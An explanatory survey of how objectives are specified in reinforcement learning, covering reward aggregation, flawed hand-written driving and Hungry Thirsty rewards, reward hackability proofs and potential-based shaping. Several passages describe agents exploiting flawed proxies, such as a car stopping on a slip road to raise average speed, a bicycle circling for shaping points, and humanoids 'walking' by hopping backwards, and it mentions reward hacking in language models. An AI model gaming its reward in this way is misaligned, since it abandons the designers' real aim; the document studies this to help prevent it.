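# Specifying complex objectives: designing rewards, changing the quantity optimised, and learning rewards from people

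## What must be specified before an agent can optimise anything?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying things and receiving a numerical score for the results. In a board game, the rules determine the score, with 1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Most tasks don't come with a score, so someone has to write one or arrange a source for it. The agent then optimises that score, which may not match what the person intended.

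Specifying an objective means turning an aim into a quantity that an agent can maximise. A designer has to decide what numerical reward the agent gets at each step, who or what produces that reward, and how to combine the rewards from a whole run into a single number.

### States, actions, rewards and value

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the environment is in some state $s_t$, such as the position of a robot. The agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a next state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent chooses actions according to its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$.

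So far nothing makes one policy better than another. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) separate the environment from the objective specification. The environment has four parts: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the starting state. An objective specification is anything that ranks the policies available in that environment.

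The commonest specification has two ingredients. A reward function $r(s, a)$ gives the agent a number after each step (some authors let it depend on the next state too). Such a reward is Markovian, because it ignores everything that happened earlier. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Together they give the return of a run:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

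The environment and the policy can both involve chance, so one policy can produce different returns on different runs. The value of a state is the average return from there onwards:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

An optimal policy is one that attains the highest possible value in every state.

Computing $V^\pi$ straight from this definition would mean following every possible future to its end. The discounted sum has a property that makes this unnecessary, and Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, build their whole treatment on it: the sum of a sequence equals its first reward plus $\gamma$ times the sum of the rest. The value of a state is therefore the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over what might happen. This is the Bellman equation:

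$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')\Big]$$

If a run gives a reward of 3 at each of four steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted sum from the last step is 3. From the third step it is $3 + 0.9 \times 3 = 5.7$, from the second it is 8.13, and from the first it is 10.317, which covers the whole run.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) sets out two consequences. First, an algorithm that knows the transition probabilities can compute the values by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ at most about half a percent of it remains after fifty passes. Second, the discounted sum always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so the agent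 would gain nothing by remembering past rewards. But many reasonable aims do require an agent to remember how the run has gone so far, and the standard objective is poorly suited to them.

The same survey describes two alternatives to the discounted sum. If a task always lasts $H$ steps, the agent can maximise the undiscounted total reward. If the task never ends, it can maximise the long-run average reward per step.

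### The reward hypothesis

All this assumes that adding up one number per step is enough. This assumption is known as the reward hypothesis, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, gave it its usual wording in 2004. He wrote that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single scalar signal that the agent receives (quoted in Bowling, Martin and colleagues, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, 2022). *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) places the hypothesis at the heart of current theory and applications, while *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it as the third of the dogmas in its title.

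Bowling and colleagues consider the reward hypothesis together with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

Several of Sutton's terms are imprecise, though, so Bowling and colleagues had to define each one before they could test the claim. They read "cumulative sum" broadly, allowing the discount factor to change from one transition to the next so that a single formula covers totals, discounted sums and averages. They also distinguish between an agent that computes the reward from its own observations and one that receives it from a designer, who may see more than the agent does. They then prove that the hypothesis holds for Markovian rewards exactly when the preferences behind the goal satisfy five axioms.

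The word "goal" is also ambiguous. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that researchers use it both for maximising return and for ordinary accomplishments such as grasping a spoon. The textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. A reward function treats any outcome as better than, worse than or equal to any other, so it cannot express a designer's view that some gain in justice and some gain in mercy cannot be compared.

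The discounted sum is still a sensible default because it is easy to compute with. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest that researchers may have chosen the standard way of combining rewards to keep the computation of value straightforward. Ease of computation is a good reason to adopt a convention, but it is weak evidence about what people's goals are like.

### Three places where a designer can act

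Suppose an agent can take one of three routes across a map. Route A gives the rewards 3, 3, 3, 3; route B gives 0, 0, 9; and route C gives 5, 2. Rewards are not discounted, so $\gamma = 1$.

| Rule for combining the rewards | A (3, 3, 3, 3) | B (0, 0, 9) | C (5, 2) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 9 | 7 | A |
| Maximum | 3 | 9 | 5 | B |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | C |
| Minimum | 3 | 0 | 2 | A |

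The winner changes even though the rewards stay the same. Tang and colleagues use a small map of the same kind to argue that the rule for combining rewards, called the aggregation, deserves as much attention as the rewards themselves. The right rule depends on what the rewards represent. If they are wages, the sum is the natural choice. If they are the measured potencies of candidate drugs, only the best one matters, and if they are safety margins, the designer probably cares about the worst. An ordinary agent uses the sum in every case unless someone changes the rule.

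The discount factor is also part of the aggregation, although it usually appears beside the reward function. The agent still chooses route A when $\gamma = 0.9$, but when $\gamma = 0.5$ that route's discounted sum falls to 5.625, against 6 for route C, so the agent switches to route C.

The designer can also keep the aggregation rule and change the per-step reward, for example by subtracting 3 points from every step to penalise time. Route A's rewards are then 0, 0, 0, 0, route B's are -3, -3, 6, and route C's are 2, -1. The sums are 0, 0 and 1, so C ranks first. The same subtraction doesn't change the order of the routes under the maximum, the mean or the minimum. Abel and Ho argue that a reward of 7 means nothing until there is a rule for combining it with other rewards and a preference for the result to refer to. They describe rewards as the atoms of a goal, and treat the way they combine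 as a separate commitment.

The line between changing the rewards and changing how they are aggregated is not firm. Bowling and colleagues note that if a designer can assign a number to every possible history, the reward for a step can be the amount by which that step changes the number. Suppose the number is the largest reward so far, starting from zero. Route A then gives rewards of 3, 0, 0, 0, because only its first step sets a new maximum. Route B gives 0, 0, 9 and route C gives 5, 0. The sums are 3, 9 and 5, the same as the old maxima, so a change of aggregation has become a change of reward. However, the new reward is no longer Markovian, because it depends on the largest reward so far, which has to be recorded. Most of the formal disputes about what rewards can do concern rewards without memory.

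Taking the expectation is also a choice about how to combine possible outcomes, just as taking the sum is a choice about how to combine rewards over time. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. A standard agent will choose the second because its average is higher, at 5.5, but a designer who has to live with the bad runs may well prefer the first.

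An agent may also have several goals. An autonomous taxi, an example from Bowling and colleagues, should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. A designer would naturally give each goal its own reward, but usually no policy is best on all of them, so the designer needs a rule for trading them off. The simplest rule is to add the rewards in a weighted sum, a form of scalarisation. Suppose one policy scores 9 for punctuality and 2 for safety, and another scores 5 for both. Equal weights favour the first policy, 11 to 10, but judging each policy by its lower score favours the second, 5 to 2. A designer could also rank policies on safety first and use punctuality only to break ties.

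The last thing to specify is the source of the reward. A designer can write the reward function by hand, let a program search for one, or train a network on human judgements and use its predictions as the reward. Such a network is called a reward model. Subramani and colleagues describe learned rewards as suited to tasks where a good reward is hard to write but an attempt is easy to judge. Few people could write a formula for a good backflip, for example, but nearly anyone can recognise one. Subramani and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model and used it to teach a simulated agent to do backflips.

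Getting rewards from a new source does not by itself change how the agent combines them. Many reward models output one number per transition, and the agent adds these up as usual. Subramani and colleagues and Skalse and Abate both observe that this design relies on the unstated assumption that a Markovian reward can capture the task. If human raters had supplied every number on the map, including the 5 and the 2 on route C, an agent that sums rewards would still take route A.

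### Two meanings of "expressing a task"

Whether a reward function expresses a task depends on what the designer means by the task. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) show this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* by imagining a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who receives only a reward signal. We must settle what Alice means by the task before we can determine whether the signal conveys it to Bob.

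On the weaker reading, the task is a particular policy, and a reward expresses it if that policy is optimal. Almost any policy can be expressed this way. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows how to construct such a reward for any deterministic policy that needs no memory. The agent receives +1 whenever it does what the policy would do, and -1 otherwise. This construction is correct but nearly useless, since anyone who can write that reward already knows the right action in every state and has little need of a learning agent.

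On the stronger reading, the reward must rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. Abel and colleagues motivate this with a small grid that contains a goal square and a fire. The instruction "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" picks out the best behaviour, but it does not distinguish an agent that stands still forever from one that walks into the fire, although Alice surely would. Skalse and Abate add that training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment. The designer therefore usually gets a suboptimal policy, so the reward has to rank those correctly too.

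The sum and the minimum both choose route A, so on the weaker reading they express the same task on this map. On the stronger reading they express different tasks, because the sum ranks B above C (9 to 7) and the minimum ranks C above B (2 to 0). If route A is too hard to learn, an agent that maximises the sum should settle for B, with its two empty steps, and an agent that maximises the minimum should settle for C.

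Alice might want something between picking out the best policy and ranking every policy. She might sort policies only into acceptable and unacceptable, and ask that every acceptable one score higher than every unacceptable one. She might rank some policies and stay indifferent about the rest. Or she might rank whole trajectories, preferring those that reach the goal safely within thirty steps, then those that reach a halfway point within twenty. Abel and colleagues study all of these and find, for each, tasks that no Markovian reward can express. Skalse and Abate, like Subramani and colleagues, work with complete rankings of policies. That is a demanding standard, and even when no reward can meet it, some reward may still put the right policy first.

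## Why do hand-written reward functions go wrong?

Designers who write a reward by hand get little guidance. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found that the field's standard textbook has only four paragraphs on designing a reward when the task has no known measure of success. Most people write a plausible reward, see what the agent does with it, and change it.

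### The usual procedure

A designer begins by choosing features, which are things a program can measure at each step, such as a car's speed or whether it has hit something. Each feature gets a weight, and the reward is usually the weighted sum:

$$r(s,a) = w_1 f_1(s,a) + w_2 f_2(s,a) + \dots + w_k f_k(s,a)$$

In the 2017 paper that introduced the driving simulator CARLA, for instance, the agent earned 1 point per metre of progress along the route and 0.05 points for each extra km/h of speed. It lost points for collision damage, driving on the pavement and straying into the other lane.

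The designer then picks a learning algorithm, trains an agent and watches it. If the behaviour looks wrong, the designer changes a weight or adds a feature and trains again. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox reports that 92% of 24 expert practitioners had used this kind of trial and error for their most recent reward. Eight teams that had published driving rewards all described the same process to Knox and colleagues.

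Judging an agent by watching it requires a standard other than the reward. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto called this standard the fitness in 2009, to separate what the designer cares about from what the agent learns from. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) writes the designer's problem as follows:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}(R))\big]$$

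Here $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the policy a learning algorithm produces when training on the reward $R$, and $F$ is the fitness of that policy. For a robot hand, the reward might combine closeness to the object, contact and height, while the fitness is how reliably the trained hand picks up the object.

The best reward by this standard need not be the fitness itself. Singh and colleagues used a task called Hungry Thirsty, in which an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness is the number of steps it spends not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. A reward for not being hungry matches the task exactly, but the agent learns nothing from it until it has found the water and then the food by chance. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), which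 reused the task, reports that Singh and colleagues got the best results from a reward that also encouraged the agent to go to the water, by making being hungry and thirsty (-0.05) slightly worse than being only hungry (-0.01).

A reward can fail in two ways. The behaviour that earns the most reward may have low fitness, or it may have high fitness but the algorithm never finds it. DeepMind (2020) attributes agents' exploitation of loopholes in their task to the specification, not the learning algorithm. This fairly describes the first failure, but the second depends on both the reward and the algorithm, since a reward that suits one algorithm can leave another stuck.

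### Omissions, weights and proxies

The simplest mistake is to leave something out. A driving reward with a term for progress but none for comfort gives the agent no reason to avoid harsh braking and acceleration. Leaving comfort out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, even if the designer didn't intend that.

Weights are hard to choose because the features, such as minutes, injuries and traffic fines, rarely share a unit. In Knox and colleagues' reconstruction of the CARLA reward, collision damage runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.00002. Progress earns 1 point per metre, so wrecking the car completely reduces the reward by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. A car that drives half of a one-kilometre route and then crashes earns about 501 points, while a car that stays parked earns 0. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, and point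 out that the US Department of Transportation already does this for a statistical life, which it valued at $11.6 million in 2020. They knew of no driving reward that used money as its unit.

The features in a reward function are often stand-ins for what the designer wants, and a stand-in can be wrong even before an agent exploits it. Suppose a taxi earns reward for the fraction of the route it completes. One taxi always stops halfway, while another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both earn the same average reward, but most passengers would much rather have the second.

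Other proxies are reasonable until an agent optimises them. Good drivers tend to stay in their lane, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from someone who is driving erratically. The correlation between lane-keeping and good driving came from drivers who weren't trying to maximise lane-keeping. Of the 19 driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 included hints of this kind about how to drive in their reward functions, a practice known as reward shaping. In one of them, a racing agent missed the best line around the track partly because it was rewarded for staying in the centre.

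### Eight checks, and what nine driving rewards imply about crashes

Knox and colleagues examined 10 of the 19 papers in detail. They had to write to the authors for missing details, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. They then proposed eight checks that designers can apply to a reward function. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a fault, and failing any of the others is a warning.

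| Check | What the designer looks for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for how the agent acts, not for what it achieves | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; none of the 8 examined in detail discussed its safety |
| Order of preference | A clearly worse run with a higher return | 7 of the 9 papers that allow the calculation |
| Tolerance of risk | A higher accident rate than people would accept | All 9 |
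| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | Nothing catastrophic; one clear case in a racing game |
| Missing features | Outcomes that matter but have no term | No count |
| Redundant features | Two terms that measure the same outcome, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
| Trial and error | Weights tuned until one particular agent behaves well | All 8 teams that described their process |
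| Incomplete description | Details of the problem that the paper leaves out | 9 of 10 papers |

The check on preferences compares a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. Yet seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher return, although one of the seven comes from the racing game, where real-world safety doesn't matter. Knox shows how easily this happens with a car that earns 1 point for each of four stretches of road and then loses 1 point for crashing. Its return is 3, while a parked car gets 0. A penalty of 1 can seem large enough if the designer compares it with the reward for a single step instead of the total for the whole drive.

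A reward can rank these outcomes correctly and still tolerate far too many crashes. Suppose success is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash -50. The order is right, but a policy that crashes on one trip in ten averages $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so it beats staying parked. To find out how much risk a reward tolerates, the designer looks for the success rate $p$ at which driving and staying parked come out equal:

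$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Knox and colleagues applied this to the two rewards that had passed the previous check. One, from Isele and colleagues (2018), is used to train a car to get through an intersection. It gives −0.01 for each 0.2-second step, +1 for getting across and −10 for a collision. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and covers about 20 metres.

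- A successful crossing takes 20 steps, so its return is $-0.2 + 1 = 0.8$.
- A crash halfway comes after 10 steps, so its return is $-0.1 - 10 = -10.1$.
- A car that stays put until the 20-second limit uses 100 steps, so its return is $-1$.

Solving $-1 = 0.8p - 10.1(1-p)$ gives $p = 9.1/10.9 \approx 0.835$. An agent that maximises this reward should therefore prefer driving to waiting even if it crashes on nearly one crossing in six. At that rate, it completes about 5.06 crossings and half of another for each crash, or one collision every 0.11 km.

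The other reward tolerates a collision every 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. By the same arithmetic, the intersection reward's collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to require even those drivers' level of safety.

These figures are rough because they compare a 20-metre turn with ordinary driving, most of which is easier, and leave out discounting. But applying the discount factor of 0.99 that Isele and colleagues used only moves $p$ to about 0.87, and no plausible correction closes a several-thousandfold gap.

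A permanently low penalty for crashing makes learning easier by changing what the agent is supposed to learn. A designer might defend it on the grounds that a beginner crashes often, so a severe penalty may teach the agent that never moving is safest. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that the designer should deal with it in the training method. The penalty could start small and rise to its proper value as the driving improves, or the agent could start from a policy that already drives fairly well.

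### What happened when experts wrote rewards

The driving papers describe finished rewards but not how people arrived at them. Booth and colleagues watched people design rewards, but first they tested how much a reward's success depends on the agent that learns from it. Their version of Hungry Thirsty lasts 200 steps, and each reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent not hungry over all of training. Then they changed a setting and ranked the rewards again.

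The rankings were almost unrelated. When the discount factor or the learning rate changed, the correlations between rankings were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. When Booth and colleagues compared four learning algorithms on a smaller set of 107 rewards, the correlations ranged from -0.08 to 0.25. One reward led to an average of roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 when it was 0.99.

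Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. Two qualifications apply. Their score is a total over all of training, so it doesn't separate how fast an agent learns from how well it ends up behaving. The discount factor is also part of the rule that combines rewards, so changing it changes the agent's objective, not just how it learns. Even with these qualifications, a designer who copies a reward from another paper and uses it with different settings can still run into this problem.

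For the study of people, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 participants with experience or training in reinforcement learning from four US research universities. Seventeen were PhD students, and the rest ranged from advanced undergraduates to one postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty, and anyone whose agent finished in the top ten would get a $10 bonus. The food and water could be in adjacent or opposite corners, and the reward had to work in every layout.

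Booth and colleagues called a reward valid if the best policy under it avoided hunger as well as the best policy under the exact task reward. In a world of at most 36 squares, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid when the food and water were close together, but only 14 were when they were in opposite corners. So 16 of the 30 experts (53%) had written a reward that didn't specify the task.

The reward from participant 25 shows what went wrong. This person thought it best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and gave that state 1, with 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, -0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and -1 for being both. This ranking is quite sensible, but if the food is nine steps from the water, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and go hungry. An agent that keeps drinking gets 0.3 at every step. If it walks to the food, it can eat for about ten steps, on average,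 before it gets thirsty, which earns about 10 points, but it then loses up to 9 points walking back. The whole trip takes nearly thirty steps and earns about 4 points even if the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way out, while drinking for the same time earns more than 8.

Of the experts, 83% set at least some reward values by judging how good each state was, and only 30% remarked on how rewards would accumulate. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards. Knowing about the problem didn't always prevent it. Participant 23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would sit at the water collecting it, but then submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. The function failed for that reason in the opposite-corners layout.

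The experts also overfitted. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout. Fifteen of them (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. For example, Participant 20 discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with one algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. The test is hard because it ignores the algorithm each participant had chosen, so the 68% is stronger evidence of fragile rewards than of poor judgement.

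Nearly all the experts (97%) also added hints to the reward in Hungry Thirsty, although every available algorithm could learn from the exact task reward. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) found a similar preference when participants tuned a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Of the 11 participants, 10 chose a reward that gives frequent feedback over one that depends only on the outcome.

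### Are goals easier to write than rewards?

If people struggle to turn what they want into numbers, they might do better by listing what should be true at the end. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested this with people who were not AI experts. In the main study, 15 participants watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they wrote a goal (a list of facts to be achieved) and a reward (points for taking an action while some fact holds). Rani and colleagues expected goals to be easier.

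Participants got about 18% of the goals right and 47% of the rewards. Most of the wrong goals included facts that were true only partway through, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" in a video that ends with the robot putting it down. A reward can give points for an intermediate step, but a goal that lists one may be impossible to achieve. When Rani and colleagues changed the videos to highlight facts as they became false, five new participants got 73% of the goals right and 67% of the rewards. In a third version, where points were attached only to facts, both figures were 67%.

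People still found goals less work. They took an average of 149 seconds to write a reward and 82 to write a goal, and they rated writing rewards as more demanding (12.7 against 9.4 on a 20-point scale). About 87% said goals were easier to specify. Fifteen other participants, asked to predict a robot's behaviour from a specification, did about equally well with goals (93%) and rewards (91%).

These results seem at odds with the experts' 53% failure rate, but the tasks were much easier. Nothing happened by chance, the agent couldn't get stuck in a loop, and the interface listed every relevant fact. Rani and colleagues also used the weaker of the two senses in which a reward can express a task, counting a reward as correct if the behaviour in the video was optimal under it, even if other behaviour was too. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that numbers themselves are the obstacle.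 The experts' trouble came from chance, distance and repetition, which all make it harder to predict what the rewards will add up to.

### Any imperfect proxy can be exploited in principle

More careful designers would make fewer mistakes, but there is a mathematical limit to how safe an imperfect proxy can be, which Joar Skalse, Nikolaus Howe, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and David Krueger proved in 2022. They call a pair of rewards hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected return under the first reward while lowering it under the second. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value, or the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order.

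Suppose a delivery robot can deliver a parcel intact, deliver it damaged or not deliver it, and these outcomes have true values of 2, 1 and 0. The designer's proxy counts deliveries, so it gives 1, 1 and 0. It gives damaged and intact deliveries the same reward, but it never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. It can still misrank robots whose outcomes vary. A robot that delivers intact parcels 80% of the time, and nothing otherwise, has an average true value of 1.6, while one that always delivers damaged parcels has a true value of 1. The proxy gives them 0.8 and 1, so it ranks the worse robot higher.

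| Policy | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Intact 80% of the time, nothing 20% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Always damaged | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Switching from the careful robot to the careless one raises the proxy reward but lowers the true value. The proxy already had this flaw, which becomes visible when the choices include both robots.

The general proof rests on the occupancy measure $d_\pi(s,a)$, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. The expected return is linear in it:

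$$J_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

The occupancy measures of all policies form a solid shape. For each non-trivial reward, the return rises fastest in a single direction, which is the same at every point. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be unit vectors in these directions for the two rewards. If they are identical, the rewards rank every policy the same way. If they differ by an angle $\theta$, a small step from a point inside the shape in the direction $g_1 - g_2$ raises the first return and lowers the second, each in proportion to $1 - \cos\theta$. A small enough step stays inside the shape, so the new point is also the occupancy measure of some policy.

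The theorem shows that a bad trade exists among the policies, but not that training will find it or that the loss will be large. If the agent can choose only among finitely many policies, some imperfect proxies are safe. A designer still can't expect a proxy to be harmless just because it never openly contradicts the goal. How much harm it does depends on which policies training reaches.

### Stronger agents find more of the flaws

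In an early experiment in 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt designed flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose management and an Atari game. They varied how capable the agents were, for example by using larger networks or longer training. The more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward but less of the true reward than the weaker ones.

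In one of the traffic tasks, cars merge onto a motorway. The true aim was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. When the agent used a small neural network, the car it controlled merged normally, but with a larger network the car stopped on the slip road and never joined. Merging slows the many cars already on the motorway, so staying put raised the average speed, even though the stopped car never finished its journey. The change came suddenly as the network grew, and Pan and colleagues found several such thresholds, at which behaviour shifted and the true reward dropped sharply.

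Pan and colleagues showed in their experiment that good behaviour from a weak agent is poor evidence that a reward is sound. They planted the flaws deliberately, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary rewards contain them. Researchers have since seen reward hacking in language models too.

### How much does repeated adjustment catch?

Designers can reply that they don't expect the first draft of a reward to be right, and that they watch the agent to find the mistakes. Some evidence supports this. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and think the most likely reason is that trial and error had already removed them. Half of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study changed a reward at least once because they had spotted a specific error in it. Knox and colleagues also approve of one kind of adjustment, in which the designer learns something about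 what the task requires from the agent's behaviour and changes the reward to match.

But the designer can fix only what shows up during the tests. Many of the invalid Hungry Thirsty rewards worked when the food and water were close together, so a participant who got that layout saw nothing wrong. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the ones they tested. Given Pan and colleagues' thresholds, this is risky, because the final agent may be the first one strong enough to find the flaw. None of the driving teams' adjustments had produced a reward with an acceptable crash rate, though a few lines of arithmetic reveal the error.

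Revising a hand-written reward function over more rounds may not help much. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares systems in which a language model writes the reward and then revises it. Later rounds brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because they mostly adjusted the weights in the same weighted sum of terms and seldom changed its structure.

Some errors are also hard to see. Two of the authors watched clips of trained agents and rated how well each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark's own scores for a robot arm handling objects (0.78), but only weakly for robots that care for patients (0.36) and for a simulated humanoid (0.26). One care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons at one point. That is enough to cause severe pain, but viewers can't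 see force in a video.

The humanoid benchmark's own rewards for walking and crawling also had flaws. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both of them authors, so their ratings are weak evidence about finer differences in how natural a movement looks. The most striking result doesn't depend on those differences. To rule out a quirk of training, the authors scripted policies by hand, and these earned about as much reward for "walking" and "crawling" by hopping backwards and rocking in place.

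## Can proofs, checks or automated search repair a hand-written reward?

Besides watching an agent and adjusting the reward's weights, designers can add hints in a form that provably does not change the best policy, have the agent treat the written reward as evidence of what they meant, check the reward against a person's ranking of runs before training, or have a language model write and revise it. These methods remove different errors, so a reward's worst fault can remain after one of them has been applied.

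### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a version small enough to check by hand. The agent loses 1 point for each move and gains 100 for reaching the goal, and later rewards are not discounted. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back. After a little over a hundred of these loops, it has more points than it would get by riding to the goal, and it can carry on forever.

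*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999, contains the standard fix. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The hint for a move is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

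On the bicycle's route, each position could have a potential 3 points higher than the one before it. A move forward still earns 3 extra points, but a move back now loses 3. Going forward and back loses 2 points in total, as it did before the designer added any hints.

The same cancellation happens on every run. Over three steps, the discounted hints add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

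Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after $T$ steps only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ is left. If the run never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as the potential is bounded, a condition that *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states explicitly. If the run ends, the designer has to set the final state's potential to zero, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. In both cases, the hints change the return by $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does.

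The proof for single decisions uses the Q-value $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. With the hints added, every Q-value becomes $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The amount subtracted is the same for every action in a state, so the best action doesn't change. Klassen adds that the same shift applies to the values of every policy, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other change to the reward for a transition can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment.

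This prevents one error, in which the hints become worth more than the task. If the designers of the racing agent had turned their bonus for staying in the centre of the track into a potential, the fastest line would still have earned the most. But the guarantee also preserves any mistakes in the original reward. Adding a potential to the intersection reward wouldn't change the crash rate it tolerates, nearly one crossing in six, because the returns for crossing, crashing and waiting would all shift by the same amount. The proof also depends on the agent adding up its rewards. If the agent took their maximum, for example, the potential terms might not cancel.

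### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers which policy is best but not how quickly an agent finds it. The ideal potential would be the optimal value of each state. Every state would then have a value of zero, and the agent could judge a move by its immediate reward. Designers don't know these values, but they can estimate them. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent crossed a grid on which a move went the intended way 80% of the time. Ng, Harada and Russell set the potential to minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8, roughly minus the number of moves left. They reported that such potentials could greatly reduce learning time.

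Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that an agent that learns Q-values makes the same updates whether it receives the hints or starts with the potential added to its initial Q-values. The hints help by acting as a first guess, which experience then corrects. Other agents adjust their policy directly, in whatever direction seems to raise the return. For these, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, prove that a potential does not change the average update and can make individual updates noisier.

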